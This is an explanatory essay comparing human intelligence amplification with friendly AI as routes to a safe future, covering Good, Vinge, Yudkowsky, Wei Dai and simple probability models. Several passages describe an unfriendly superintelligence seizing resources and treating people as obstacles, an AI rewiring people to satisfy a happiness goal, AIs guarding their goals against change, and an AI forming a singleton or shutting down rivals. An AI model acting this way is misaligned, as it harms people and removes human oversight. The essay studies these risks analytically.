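# Human intelligence amplification and friendly AI as routes to a safe future

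## What the two routes are and what counts as a safe outcome

Human intelligence amplification and friendly AI are two proposed routes to a safe future with minds much smarter than any living person. Intelligence amplification (IA), or human enhancement, means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or technical means. A friendly AI is a self-improving artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it grows more capable. People who favour amplification want smarter humans to exist before anyone builds a superhuman machine, while people who favour friendly AI want to build the machine directly and get its goals right. Both groups expect greater-than-human minds to decide what happens to everyone else, so they disagree mainly about which kind should come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to define friendly AI, argued for AI first in the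 2000s and has argued for augmenting humans since 2023.

### Good's argument

The expectation goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

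Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the famous passage but stops just before this condition.

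The argument does not show that a machine that could design better machines would cause an "explosion". Suppose the first redesign adds ten units of ability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on. Every generation is smarter than the last, yet the total gain never passes twenty units. An explosion would occur only if each improvement made the next one easier by more than the remaining problems got harder, and Good gave no reason to think this would happen. MIRI acknowledges that some people expect hidden obstacles of this kind to slow or stop progress. Objections about consciousness are weaker because, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out, a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, just as a chess program need not be conscious to win.

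Humans could also improve their intelligence in a repeating cycle, if enhancement made people clever enough to devise better methods of enhancement. This cycle would be much slower than a machine's if each round meant waiting for children to grow up.

### Vinge's four routes

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users. The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and based on the steady trend in hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or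 after 2030.

Vinge thought amplification was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, mainly because humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems. He argued that building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a human mind is and then constructing a machine that is all of that. He also thought amplification was already under way, though mostly unrecognised by the people doing it, because every improvement in access to information adds to natural intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He still doubted that amplification would be safer than pure AI.

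The main reason is less convincing now because it assumes, as Good largely did, that the builders of AI must first understand human thought. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, argued that large amounts of computing power can partly substitute for insight, allowing programmers to succeed without fully understanding what they have built. He considered this approach undesirable because of that lack of understanding. AI developers have since relied heavily on it, building large neural networks whose workings they only partly understand. If people can build AI without understanding how minds work, the "easier" route will not necessarily arrive first.

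Vinge's use of the term was also a little different from the later one. By amplification he meant chiefly networks and interfaces, whereas most of its present advocates have biology in mind. The main kinds of human enhancement are these:

- Embryo selection: parents using in-vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant by its polygenic scores, which are predictions of a trait that add up the small effects of many genetic variants.
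- Gene editing: doctors change the variants themselves, in an embryo or perhaps in an adult.
- Drugs and other medical treatments: these act on memory, attention or learning in a brain that already exists.
- Brain–computer interfaces: a device exchanges signals directly with the brain, as cochlear implants already do to restore hearing.
- Whole brain emulation: a computer simulates a particular brain in enough detail to think as that person does.
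- Collective enhancement: better institutions and networks let a group reason better than its members could alone.

Emulation fits the list awkwardly, since it produces a digital mind with a human origin. It would also bring speed before it brought any new depth of thought. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain would get through eleven or twelve days of thinking in a second. (MIRI gives 31 years, but that would take a speed-up of a billion.)

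### Friendly and unfriendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covers every AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including those far beyond the human level. A design therefore cannot rely on the AI being too limited to get around its rules or on it believing something false, because both safeguards would fail as the AI improves. Yudkowsky also thought it cautious to assume that nobody can constrain such an AI by force. Good had hoped for a docile machine that would explain how to control it, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one that would not need controlling because it would already have the right goals. The general problem of getting an AI to have and keep the goals its makers intend is now called alignment.

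An unfriendly AI is a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human interests or ignore them, whether or not anyone intended it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent machine with almost any goal, even proving the Riemann hypothesis, would seek the resources people depend on. They expect it would also recognise that people object and treat them as an obstacle. Greater intelligence would not correct the goal, they argue, because the ability to find effective plans can serve any aim. They note that humans also show this separation between intelligence and morality, since some brilliant people are immoral and some unintelligent people are thoroughly decent.

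Programmers' good intentions may not be enough. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Faithfully copying present values could also be a mistake, so a friendly AI has to allow for the possibility that its makers were wrong. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine the ancient Greeks coding their values into such a machine, including their acceptance of slavery.

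Control could pass from humans to machines abruptly in two ways. An AI could rapidly improve itself, as in Good's argument, or there could be what Muehlhauser and Bostrom call a computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the right software remains undiscovered, there will be enough idle computing power to run a vast number of AIs at once when someone finds it. Either mechanism would leave little time to correct a bad goal.

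### Considerate agents

Both routes put someone or something in a position to ignore everyone else. Here, a "considerate" agent is one that keeps giving weight to the interests of weaker beings as its own power grows. This is close to the everyday sense of the word, which *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) illustrates with a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up after cooking and leave some milk for the next person.

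Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned the idea into a formula. An AI agent finishes its task and leaves the world in some state $s'$, after which others have to live with the result. On that last step the agent receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for the step. Each $V$ is a hypothesis about how well others could do from a given state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The factor $\gamma$ discounts the future. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to how well others could do, respectively, and setting either to zero makes the agent ignore that term. In a stricter variant, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

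In this model, the designer chooses $\alpha_2$ and it stays constant. The dispute over the two routes is largely about what happens to $\alpha_2$ once nobody outside the agent can fix it, whether the agent is an amplified person or an AI that rewrites itself.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) offers a little evidence on what such concern depends on in present AI systems. It reports tests of how AI models treat one another, and defines "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for those others' own sake. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that showed the most welfare regard overall, showed more when it had to give up less to help, and more towards recipients with higher parameter counts, a rough measure of a model's size. The first result could be encouraging or discouraging, since a very powerful agent might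 have to give up little to look after people. The second is discouraging if it generalises, because humans would be the smaller party. Both are weak evidence, because the recipients were other AI models rather than humans, and the tests record behaviour that looks like concern without establishing that concern produced it.

### Four resting places

Underneath the disagreement lies a shared premise, which is that the present situation is unstable. Humanity can now, or will soon be able to, build things that could replace or destroy it, and no authority can reliably stop everyone from trying. Vinge argued that even governments in deadly fear of superhuman intelligence would keep moving towards it, because the competitive advantage of each advance is so great that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. On this view the world will probably settle, within a couple of centuries,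 into one of four lasting conditions:

1. Someone builds a friendly AI.
2. Someone builds an unfriendly AI.
3. Humanity dies out by other means before either happens.
4. A world government becomes powerful enough to prevent the development of advanced AI, and perhaps of amplification and brain emulation as well.

The list does not cover every possibility. A nuclear war that left a hundred thousand survivors would delay the whole process by centuries without deciding the outcome. The premise is also wrong if superhuman machines are impossible. Vinge took that possibility seriously and described a world with very powerful hardware in which no machine ever becomes aware.

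Both camps hope for the first condition. The fourth is at least survivable, but how good it is depends entirely on the government. MIRI mentions a stable global totalitarianism as one thing that could prevent an intelligence explosion. A halt, meaning an enforced stop to developing more capable general AI, is more modest than the fourth condition because governments could agree on it for a few decades and then lift it.

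Amplified humans are missing from the list because most people in this debate regard them as an intermediate stage. Bostrom, for example, argues that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because machine hardware has far higher limits than any biological brain, even an enhanced one. Enhancement could still be worthwhile if it meant that a more competent generation oversaw the transition to machine superintelligence.

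Several of the four conditions involve a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence that nobody can thwart, or an uploaded human mind that has enhanced itself and taken over. Even a moral code would qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

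A singleton can solve coordination problems, above all arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that a badly run singleton, unlike a badly run country, has no neighbours to learn from or to lose people and territory to. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that with good enough surveillance it might be "perpetually stable".

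### What "more reliable" means

A route to a safe outcome has to get three things right. It must arrive in time, before an unfriendly AI or some other catastrophe. The agent it empowers must be considerate. And the order which that agent sets up must last, because a generation of decency followed by a disaster is still a disaster. Writing $T$, $C$ and $L$ for the three conditions gives

$$P(\text{success}) = P(T)\times P(C \mid T)\times P(L \mid T, C)$$

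The second term is the probability that the agent is considerate given that it arrived in time, and the third is the probability that the order lasts given both. A product of this kind punishes a single weak factor severely. The numbers below are invented, to show only the arithmetic:

| Imaginary route | In time | Considerate | Lasts | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, with trustworthy agents | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
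| Fast, with agents that are hard to steer | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The two routes differ in almost every respect, but their totals are nearly equal. For human intelligence amplification, the slower route, making the agents perfectly considerate would raise the total only to 0.14, while doubling the chance of arriving in time would raise it to 0.22. Much of the argument between the two camps goes wrong by focusing on a single factor. One side points to the trustworthiness of people and the other to the speed of machines, and each may be right about that factor but still back the worse route.

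The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions interact. Amplification is most likely to arrive in time if AI progress stalls or governments enforce a halt, and a world that can enforce a halt is probably better than most at maintaining a good order. By contrast, friendly AI may have to win a race to arrive in time, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that a race rewards speed over safety. The winner's AI could therefore be much less likely to be considerate than if the same team had decades to spare.

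The two routes also face different obstacles to making a safe outcome last. A friendly AI strong enough to form a singleton could hold off its rivals, so most of the difficulty is in the second factor, getting its goals right. Amplified humans would have to guard against value drift, a gradual change in what they care about that they might not notice. They would also have to build a friendly superhuman machine or keep everyone else from building an unfriendly one. The alignment problem is therefore part of both products, but in the amplification route it falls under the third factor, and smarter people would be working on it.

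## The case for building a friendly AI first

Yudkowsky (2006) made the best-known case for building a friendly AI first in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book. He found it implausible that humanity could last thousands or millions of years without any mind exceeding the present upper limit on intelligence. People will therefore eventually have to face a smarter-than-human mind, which could be an AI or an enhanced human. If the first encounter goes well, that mind can help with later ones. Yudkowsky asked whether enhancing humans first was possible before asking whether it was desirable, because people who start with desirability can grow attached to an option they do not have.

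### Why one project might be enough

Much of the argument depends on how many people have to cooperate for a plan to work. Yudkowsky called a plan local if one determined group can carry it out, majoritarian if most people have to go along with it, and unanimous if a single defector can ruin it. Speeding up a good technology is local. Slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and abandoning one tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but far easier than pushing through a global political change.

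Building a friendly AI works as a local plan only if the first AI to pass some threshold determines the outcome for everyone. This assumes that an unfriendly AI that got there first could wipe out humanity, and that a friendly one could stop later hostile AIs or protect people in some other way.

The threshold might be the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. In Yudkowsky's illustration, each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements in one AI and 1.0006 in another. The first AI stops after about 1,700 improvements, while the second can continue indefinitely. The threshold might instead be a technology that lets an AI act quickly in the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that invents molecular nanotechnology, which builds machines atom by atom, six hours before its nearest rival and uses the lead to shut the rival down.

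On these assumptions, someone has to get friendly AI right only once, but must do so on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted he could not calculate this precisely. He argued that preparing for them would be worthwhile anyway, just as a bridge designed for trucks can also carry cars. If progress was slow, people could switch to making most AIs friendly.

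### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky tested the human route on a deliberately extreme proposal. Before anyone builds an AI, scientists would scan people into computers neuron by neuron and then slowly upgrade them until they were superintelligent. He gave several reasons to expect AI to arrive sooner:

- Running the scan would take far more computing power than the brain itself has, because the computer must also simulate every accident of biology that affects the brain's processing.
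- He expected the scanning to depend on nanotechnology, which could probably also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains together. (A footnote allowed that better electron microscopes might be enough.)
- Researchers would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years before they could run a whole scan, and they would have been learning from them.
- Upgrading the scanned mind would require an excellent understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.

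Anyone with all of this would already have had more than enough to build an AI.

Yudkowsky compared the choice to two ways of getting a Boeing 747. One is to build it from scratch, which is not easy. The other is to change a bird's design in small steps, each of them workable, until it is as big and fast as a 747, and then make all those changes to a live bird without killing or hurting it. He did not rule out the second way, but he said it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird. In this case, that means building a friendly AI and asking it to enhance people.

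The comparison also implies that starting with a bird, which can already fly, doesn't remove the need to learn aerodynamics. Nobody can enlarge a bird that much without knowing what keeps it in the air, and by then they know enough to build an aircraft. This is close to a direct answer to Vinge, who had thought amplification would be easier because a working mind already exists.

The argument is strong against scanning and upgrading whole brains, but weaker against milder forms of enhancement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that parts of the same knowledge would let people add neurons to a living brain, connect brains to computers or connect brains to one another. He did not show that AI must come before all of these. Genetic methods largely avoid the need to understand how the brain works. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes them as ways to "copy nature's work".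 A polygenic score predicts which genomes will tend to produce more capable brains without explaining how, just as a breeder can produce a bigger bird without knowing any aerodynamics. But breeding birds will not produce a 747, so the comparison still raises doubt about how far such methods can go.

### Easier, safer and powerful enough

Enhancement would be the better plan only if it were easier than AI, safer than AI and powerful enough to make a difference. Yudkowsky thought many people assumed all three.

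He held that a method of amplifying intelligence should be powerful enough to take a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range, not just raise an average person to an IQ of 140. Caffeine may make some people a little sharper, but it will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. If a method produces nobody smarter than the smartest people alive, he argued, the time and money might be better spent recruiting one of them to work on the problem.

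This standard looks too strict because it counts only the best mind. If enhancement produced ten thousand people as able as today's best scientists, none would have exceeded the upper limit on intelligence, but together they might solve problems that a handful of them could not.

Yudkowsky's main worry about the difficulty of enhancing human intelligence was how long it would take. Biologists would have to work around awkward features of the brain left by natural selection, and regulators might not approve human experiments. Even geniuses take years to learn a subject, so an enhanced person would need either a long education or a still larger enhancement to shorten it. Yudkowsky had considered both routes at the start of his career and chose AI mainly because he did not expect strong enhancement to arrive soon enough.

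He thought that the risk of insanity would rise the further a brain moved from the conditions in which it evolved. A substantially enhanced person who went bad would be a global danger too. The first danger that occurred to him was that such a person might be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI.

He was much less sure of his conclusion than his comparison with the 747 suggests. He was not strongly confident that friendly AI was either easier or safer than enhancement. He wrote that a technique might exist that met all three demands, and that he might change jobs if so. He also accepted that successful enhancement would make friendly AI easier to build, but he doubted that anyone could reverse the order in which the two technologies would naturally arrive.

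### The asymmetry argument

Yudkowsky was unsure which technology was easier, so he needed an argument that did not depend on the answer. He asked what would happen if people who could work on friendly AI chose to leave the problem to enhanced humans. The table sets out his reasoning.

| Which is easier | Work on friendly AI now | Deliberately wait for enhanced humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancement, by a wide margin | Costs little, since enhanced people arrive first and can take over | Gains little, since they would have arrived first anyway |
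| Neither, or only just | Unclear, since the work could affect which arrives first | Could help |
| AI | Gives some chance that the first powerful AI is friendly | Could be fatal, since nobody is ready for the first AI |

Yudkowsky wrote that waiting could help in only a relatively small region of possibility and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large one. He did not say where the small region lies, but it seems to fit best in the middle row, because a shift of effort can change the winner only when the race is close.

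The case for building friendly AI first is stronger if it needs long preparation, and Yudkowsky gave reasons to think it does. He did not think programmers could invent a friendliness module when they first needed it and plug it into a finished AI. He also cited research on the "ten-year rule", which holds that nobody does outstanding work in a field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart composed symphonies as a child, but he did not write outstanding ones until he was about seventeen. Yudkowsky did not expect late funding to make up for a late start. He predicted that if a large foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it without being interested in the problem.

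The weak point is the inference that a close race is unlikely because the middle row covers a small region. That region looks small if AI might take anything from ten years to ten thousand. But if AI is more than a century away, enhanced people or emulations will probably arrive first whatever anyone does, so the choice matters only if AI could arrive within about a hundred years. Strong enhancement could plausibly arrive in that time too, so a close race is not such a remote possibility.

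### Wei Dai's reply

The computer engineer Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, made that point about the time horizon. His more basic objection was that "AI" in the table stands for two projects of different difficulty. A friendly AI has to be as capable as an unfriendly one and also have the right goals, so it is at least as hard to build and probably much harder. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and friendly AI is much harder, the close race is between enhancement and unfriendly AI. In that case, the people trying to build a friendly AI will probably not win, although they can still influence who does.

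Dai expected people trying to build a friendly AI to have a mostly bad influence. They would take money and talent away from enhancement. Unless they kept their work almost perfectly secret, their ideas and code would leak to developers who cared less about safety. Their ambition would also provoke competitors, and they might build an unfriendly AI by mistake. It is also hard to campaign for slower AI development while trying to build an AI.

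His reply therefore changes the "work now" cell in the middle row from "unclear" to "harmful". A little algebra shows when this happens. Let $q$ be the chance that enhanced people arrive before any powerful AI if nobody tries to build a friendly one, and let $s$ be the chance that they then bring about a safe outcome. Let $f$ be the chance that a friendly AI project succeeds before anything else arrives, and let $d$ be the amount by which the project lowers $q$. Waiting succeeds with probability $qs$, and working succeeds with probability $f + (q-d)s$. Working is better only if

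$$f > d\,s$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $f = 0.02$ and $s = 0.5$. In a close race, the project might lower the chance that enhancement wins by ten percentage points. Then $ds = 0.05$, which is greater than $f$, so waiting is better. In a lopsided race, the project might lower that chance by only one point. Then $ds = 0.005$, which is less than $f$, so working is better. In his table, Yudkowsky implicitly treats $d$ as small everywhere. Dai replies that $d$ is large in exactly the cases where the decision matters, and that $f$ is small in all of them.

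The reply has less force in the bottom row. One critic suspected that unfriendly AI was much easier than any enhancement strong enough to help, in which case waiting for enhanced humans would still be fatal. Dai answered that enhancement nevertheless had the better odds, because its difficulty is logically independent of unfriendly AI's and so might turn out to be lower, whereas friendly AI can never be easier than unfriendly AI. This is logically correct, but it does not show that enhancement is likely to be fast enough, since enhancement could also turn out to be far harder than unfriendly AI.

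Dai's estimate that friendly AI is much harder came mostly from intuition. He argued that humans seem barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the same intelligence were also enough to build a friendly one. If friendly AI needed at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there would be little point in starting without them. Another participant objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, noting that the same species invented both the windmill and the space shuttle. This is a fair objection to a fixed threshold, but accumulating knowledge takes time, and a close race leaves little of it. Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic, and in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he attributed this more to technical difficulties than to social ones.

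Dai suggested that research on friendly AI avoid "dual use" topics, which would help anyone build an AI of any kind, rather than stop entirely. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is partly dual use, whereas metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, helps mainly with friendly AI. This narrows his disagreement with Yudkowsky quite a lot, because Yudkowsky argued against doing nothing about friendly AI, and Dai's objection applies mostly to racing to build one.

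Dai has since argued that the plan by Yudkowsky's institute to build the first friendly AI helped inspire the founding of DeepMind, and through it the current race between AI companies. If he is right, $d$ was large. The claim is hard to check because AI's commercial promise would have attracted companies sooner or later anyway.

### Designed minds and evolved minds

Yudkowsky chose AI mainly because of timing, but he also thought a designed mind would be safer to upgrade than an evolved one. The brain's complex machinery evolved to work within narrow limits, and small disturbances can damage it. Merely changing the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia. The brain faced no selection pressure to be easy to modify or to have wide safety margins.

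*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that programmers may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even though they cannot guarantee that it will succeed. For example, nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it was searching for winning positions.

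Guarantees matter because small risks accumulate. A self-improving AI might need to make a million successive changes to its own code without a catastrophic error. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the AI would avoid disaster only about 37 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, the risk per change would have to be about one in ten million. No brain surgeon or geneticist works to anything like that standard. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought programmers might, because a computer chip executes code almost perfectly deterministically, which makes mathematical proof possible in principle. They also expected most AIs to protect their own goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

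The 2006 chapter acknowledged that humans have an important advantage here, because a kind person already has all the moral complexity that makes a decision "friendly", while an AI's designers would have to build it in. Enhancement therefore starts with a better mind but risks damaging it at each step. A friendly AI might get through such steps undamaged, but only if someone has first managed to specify a good mind.

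### What trained neural networks have changed

These safety arguments assume that somebody designs the AI. Yudkowsky ended the chapter by calling for people to build AI as "the exact application of an exact art", and he thought they could succeed only if they came to understand intelligence.

In practice, developers build a large neural network and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, without writing the rules by which it reaches decisions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* reworks the old analogy between flight and intelligence to fit this approach. It lists features of birds that have no plausible counterpart in machines, such as sensing tiny eddies of air between the feathers and responding by instinct. Aircraft fly without these features. A speaker in the piece argues that for neural networks, too, the key variables seem to be size and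 training time, so there is much less need for theory.

That undercuts the premise that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. It also counts against the suspicion of Yudkowsky and colleagues that AI was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and which faster hardware would not solve. Yudkowsky's case on timing is stronger without these premises, because if developers can skip the theory, AI should arrive even sooner relative to enhancement than he supposed.

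The safety argument is weakened much more. The chip is still deterministic, but that helps little when no readable line of code specifies the network's goals. Developers cannot inspect the network the way someone might have inspected Deep Blue, and they cannot prove that further training will leave its goals unchanged. In this respect a trained network resembles an evolved brain more than a designed machine, since trial and adjustment produced both. It keeps some practical advantages over a brain, because developers can copy it, test changes on the copy and restore a saved version if something goes wrong. These precautions are useful but fall well short of the guarantees that were supposed to make AI safer to upgrade than a brain.

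Yudkowsky preferred a local plan partly because a small group could hope to fund it. Training the most capable systems now costs far more than a small non-profit institute can raise, so such a group can no longer expect to build the first powerful AI on its own. It would have to persuade the large companies, or the governments that regulate them, and the plan would then start to look majoritarian.

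In 2006, Yudkowsky thought neural networks unsuitable for friendly AI because their users could not see how they reached decisions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had based his proposals for safe AI on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the draft chapter cited his work as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning with one specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He described reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and pointed out that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Hibbard was right about the distinction, but it matters less now because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train neural networks, and separating motives from means in a design does not let anyone read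 the trained system's motives.

The chapter also described a worst case, in which powerful AI techniques would mature until people could combine them into an unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a friendly one without redoing thirty years of AI research. If today's networks are as unsuitable for friendly AI as Yudkowsky believed, this has largely come true. Unfriendly AI has become easier to build, while work on friendly AI in his original sense would have to restart from an earlier point. The gap in difficulty, on which Dai's reply depends, is then wider than when Dai made it.

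## The case for making humans smarter first

Wei Dai argued in 2011 that if friendly AI is much harder to build than unfriendly AI, one remedy is to have smarter people build it. Like Yudkowsky, he did not expect a world without smarter-than-human minds to last, and he thought the choice of route depended heavily on how smart the builders need to be.

### Two thresholds

Dai thought humans were barely clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, and doubted that they would happen to be clever enough to build a friendly one too. His argument assumes that building each kind of AI takes a minimum level of intelligence, below which the builders have a negligible chance of success.

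The reasoning is easier to check with symbols. Let $x$ be the intelligence of the best available builders, $\theta_U$ the minimum for building an unfriendly superintelligence and $\theta_F$ the minimum for building a friendly one. Since friendly AI is at least as hard to build, $\theta_F$ cannot be lower than $\theta_U$. Today's builders can therefore succeed only if

$$\theta_U \le \theta_F \le x$$

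If humans are only just clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, then $x$ is barely above $\theta_U$. For humans to be able to build a friendly AI too, $\theta_F$ would have to fall in the narrow range between $\theta_U$ and $x$, and nothing known about the problem suggests that it does. Dai therefore thought the chance of success was low even with unlimited funding.

The argument depends on humans being "only just" clever enough. One sceptic replied that people look barely able to do most things when those things first become possible. In 1903 people could barely get an aeroplane off the ground, and 66 years later, with the same brains, they landed on the Moon. If humans are well above $\theta_U$ and just haven't had enough time, the strip is wide and $\theta_F$ could easily fall inside it.

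The success of neural networks weakens the argument from coincidence, because it suggests that $\theta_U$ is lower than Dai supposed. But it also gives a more direct reason to expect a gap, because developers have found no equally easy way to give AI reliable goals.

### The inverted U

Dai also considered the risk that people trying to build a friendly AI would accidentally build an unfriendly one. He thought it safe to assume that this risk first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases.

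The risk of an accident can be pictured as a curve that rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. At very low intelligence the risk is close to zero, because the builders cannot make anything powerful enough to be dangerous. It climbs as they become able to build a powerful machine but not to get its goals right or notice that they have failed. At higher intelligence it falls again, because the builders either get the goals right or realise that they are not ready and hold off.

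A simple model produces this shape. If $A(x)$ is the chance that builders of intelligence $x$ complete a powerful AI, and $F(x)$ is the chance that it is friendly if they do, then the risk of an accident is

$$R(x) = A(x)\,[1 - F(x)]$$

Both chances rise with intelligence, but $A$ rises first. With invented numbers:

| Builders | Complete a powerful AI | It is friendly | Risk of accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
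| Well below today's best | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Today's best | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Slightly enhanced | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Strongly enhanced | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The third row is a problem for Dai's argument. If today's researchers are still to the left of the peak, making them a little smarter increases the risk, and only larger gains reduce it. Dai did not say where on the curve they are, so his argument supports strong enhancement much better than mild enhancement, unless people stop building powerful AI while they pass the peak.

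Dai proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose IQ he put at 180 or more. In the meantime, people would try to delay all significant AI projects until those children had grown up and become researchers. If even they could not attempt a friendly AI without unacceptable risk, Dai expected them to realise it and look for a more indirect route, such as producing people smarter still. He also thought a failed attempt at enhancement would be less disastrous than a failed attempt at friendly AI, because human values would be more likely to retain some influence over the future.

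One critic asked Dai for evidence that researchers as intelligent as von Neumann would find the gap between unfriendly and friendly AI significantly smaller. As a test, the critic suggested that such researchers should be at least twice as likely to make a powerful AI friendly. Dai had no such evidence.

### Can time replace intelligence?

One participant supported the objection that knowledge accumulates by pointing out that people had invented probability theory within the last five hundred years, utility theory within the last hundred and a formal theory of causality within the last fifty. Even at one fundamental breakthrough a century, another five hundred years would bring five more, and the participant thought it odd to assume that humans would still be only just clever enough. Dai replied that only the next hundred years matter to the choice, and the participant accepted that Dai's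 intuition was much more plausible over that period.

Others argued that less able people can still learn and do science, only more slowly. Dai thought some subjects require a minimum level of ability. Building a windmill takes mechanical intuition and trial and error, but building a space shuttle takes higher mathematics, which people below a certain level cannot learn however long they have. Nobody in the exchange could show whether building friendly AI is more like building a windmill or a space shuttle.

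In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing to finish before someone built unfriendly AI, which is easier. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140, because he knew too many very intelligent people with alarming ideas about what a superintelligence should maximise. He also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can have high IQs without being rational.

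This is a serious problem for the amplification route, because a method that raises test scores might not improve the important abilities. But Muehlhauser's estimate doesn't support racing to build a friendly AI either, since it assumes there is no race. It implies that a long enough delay might be enough without enhancement.

One reader replied that Muehlhauser should have asked how often a team with an IQ of 150 would wrongly believe it had built a friendly AI, rather than whether it could eventually build one. The first attempt may be the only one, so that mistake could be fatal.

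Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has a 10 per cent chance of producing a sound design. It always recognises a sound design, but mistakes an unsound one for a sound one 30 per cent of the time. When this team announces success, it is right only 27 per cent of the time. Doubling its chance of producing a sound design raises that figure to 45 per cent. Cutting the rate at which it accepts unsound designs from 30 per cent to 1 per cent instead raises the figure to 92 per cent. In this example, better judgement about one's own work helps far more than extra inventiveness, and Yudkowsky later made such judgement the centre of his case for enhancement.

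### "Back off and augment"

By 2022 Yudkowsky had largely given up on friendly AI. On 1 April that year he announced, nominally as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that it was obvious that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

The day after *Time* published his call for a moratorium on further AI training runs, Yudkowsky stated the new position in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked what the plan would be if a halt gained a few years. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that his hope was human intelligence enhancement. He said a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter, because that had a chance of going right, while building an extremely smart AI had no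 realistic chance at this point.

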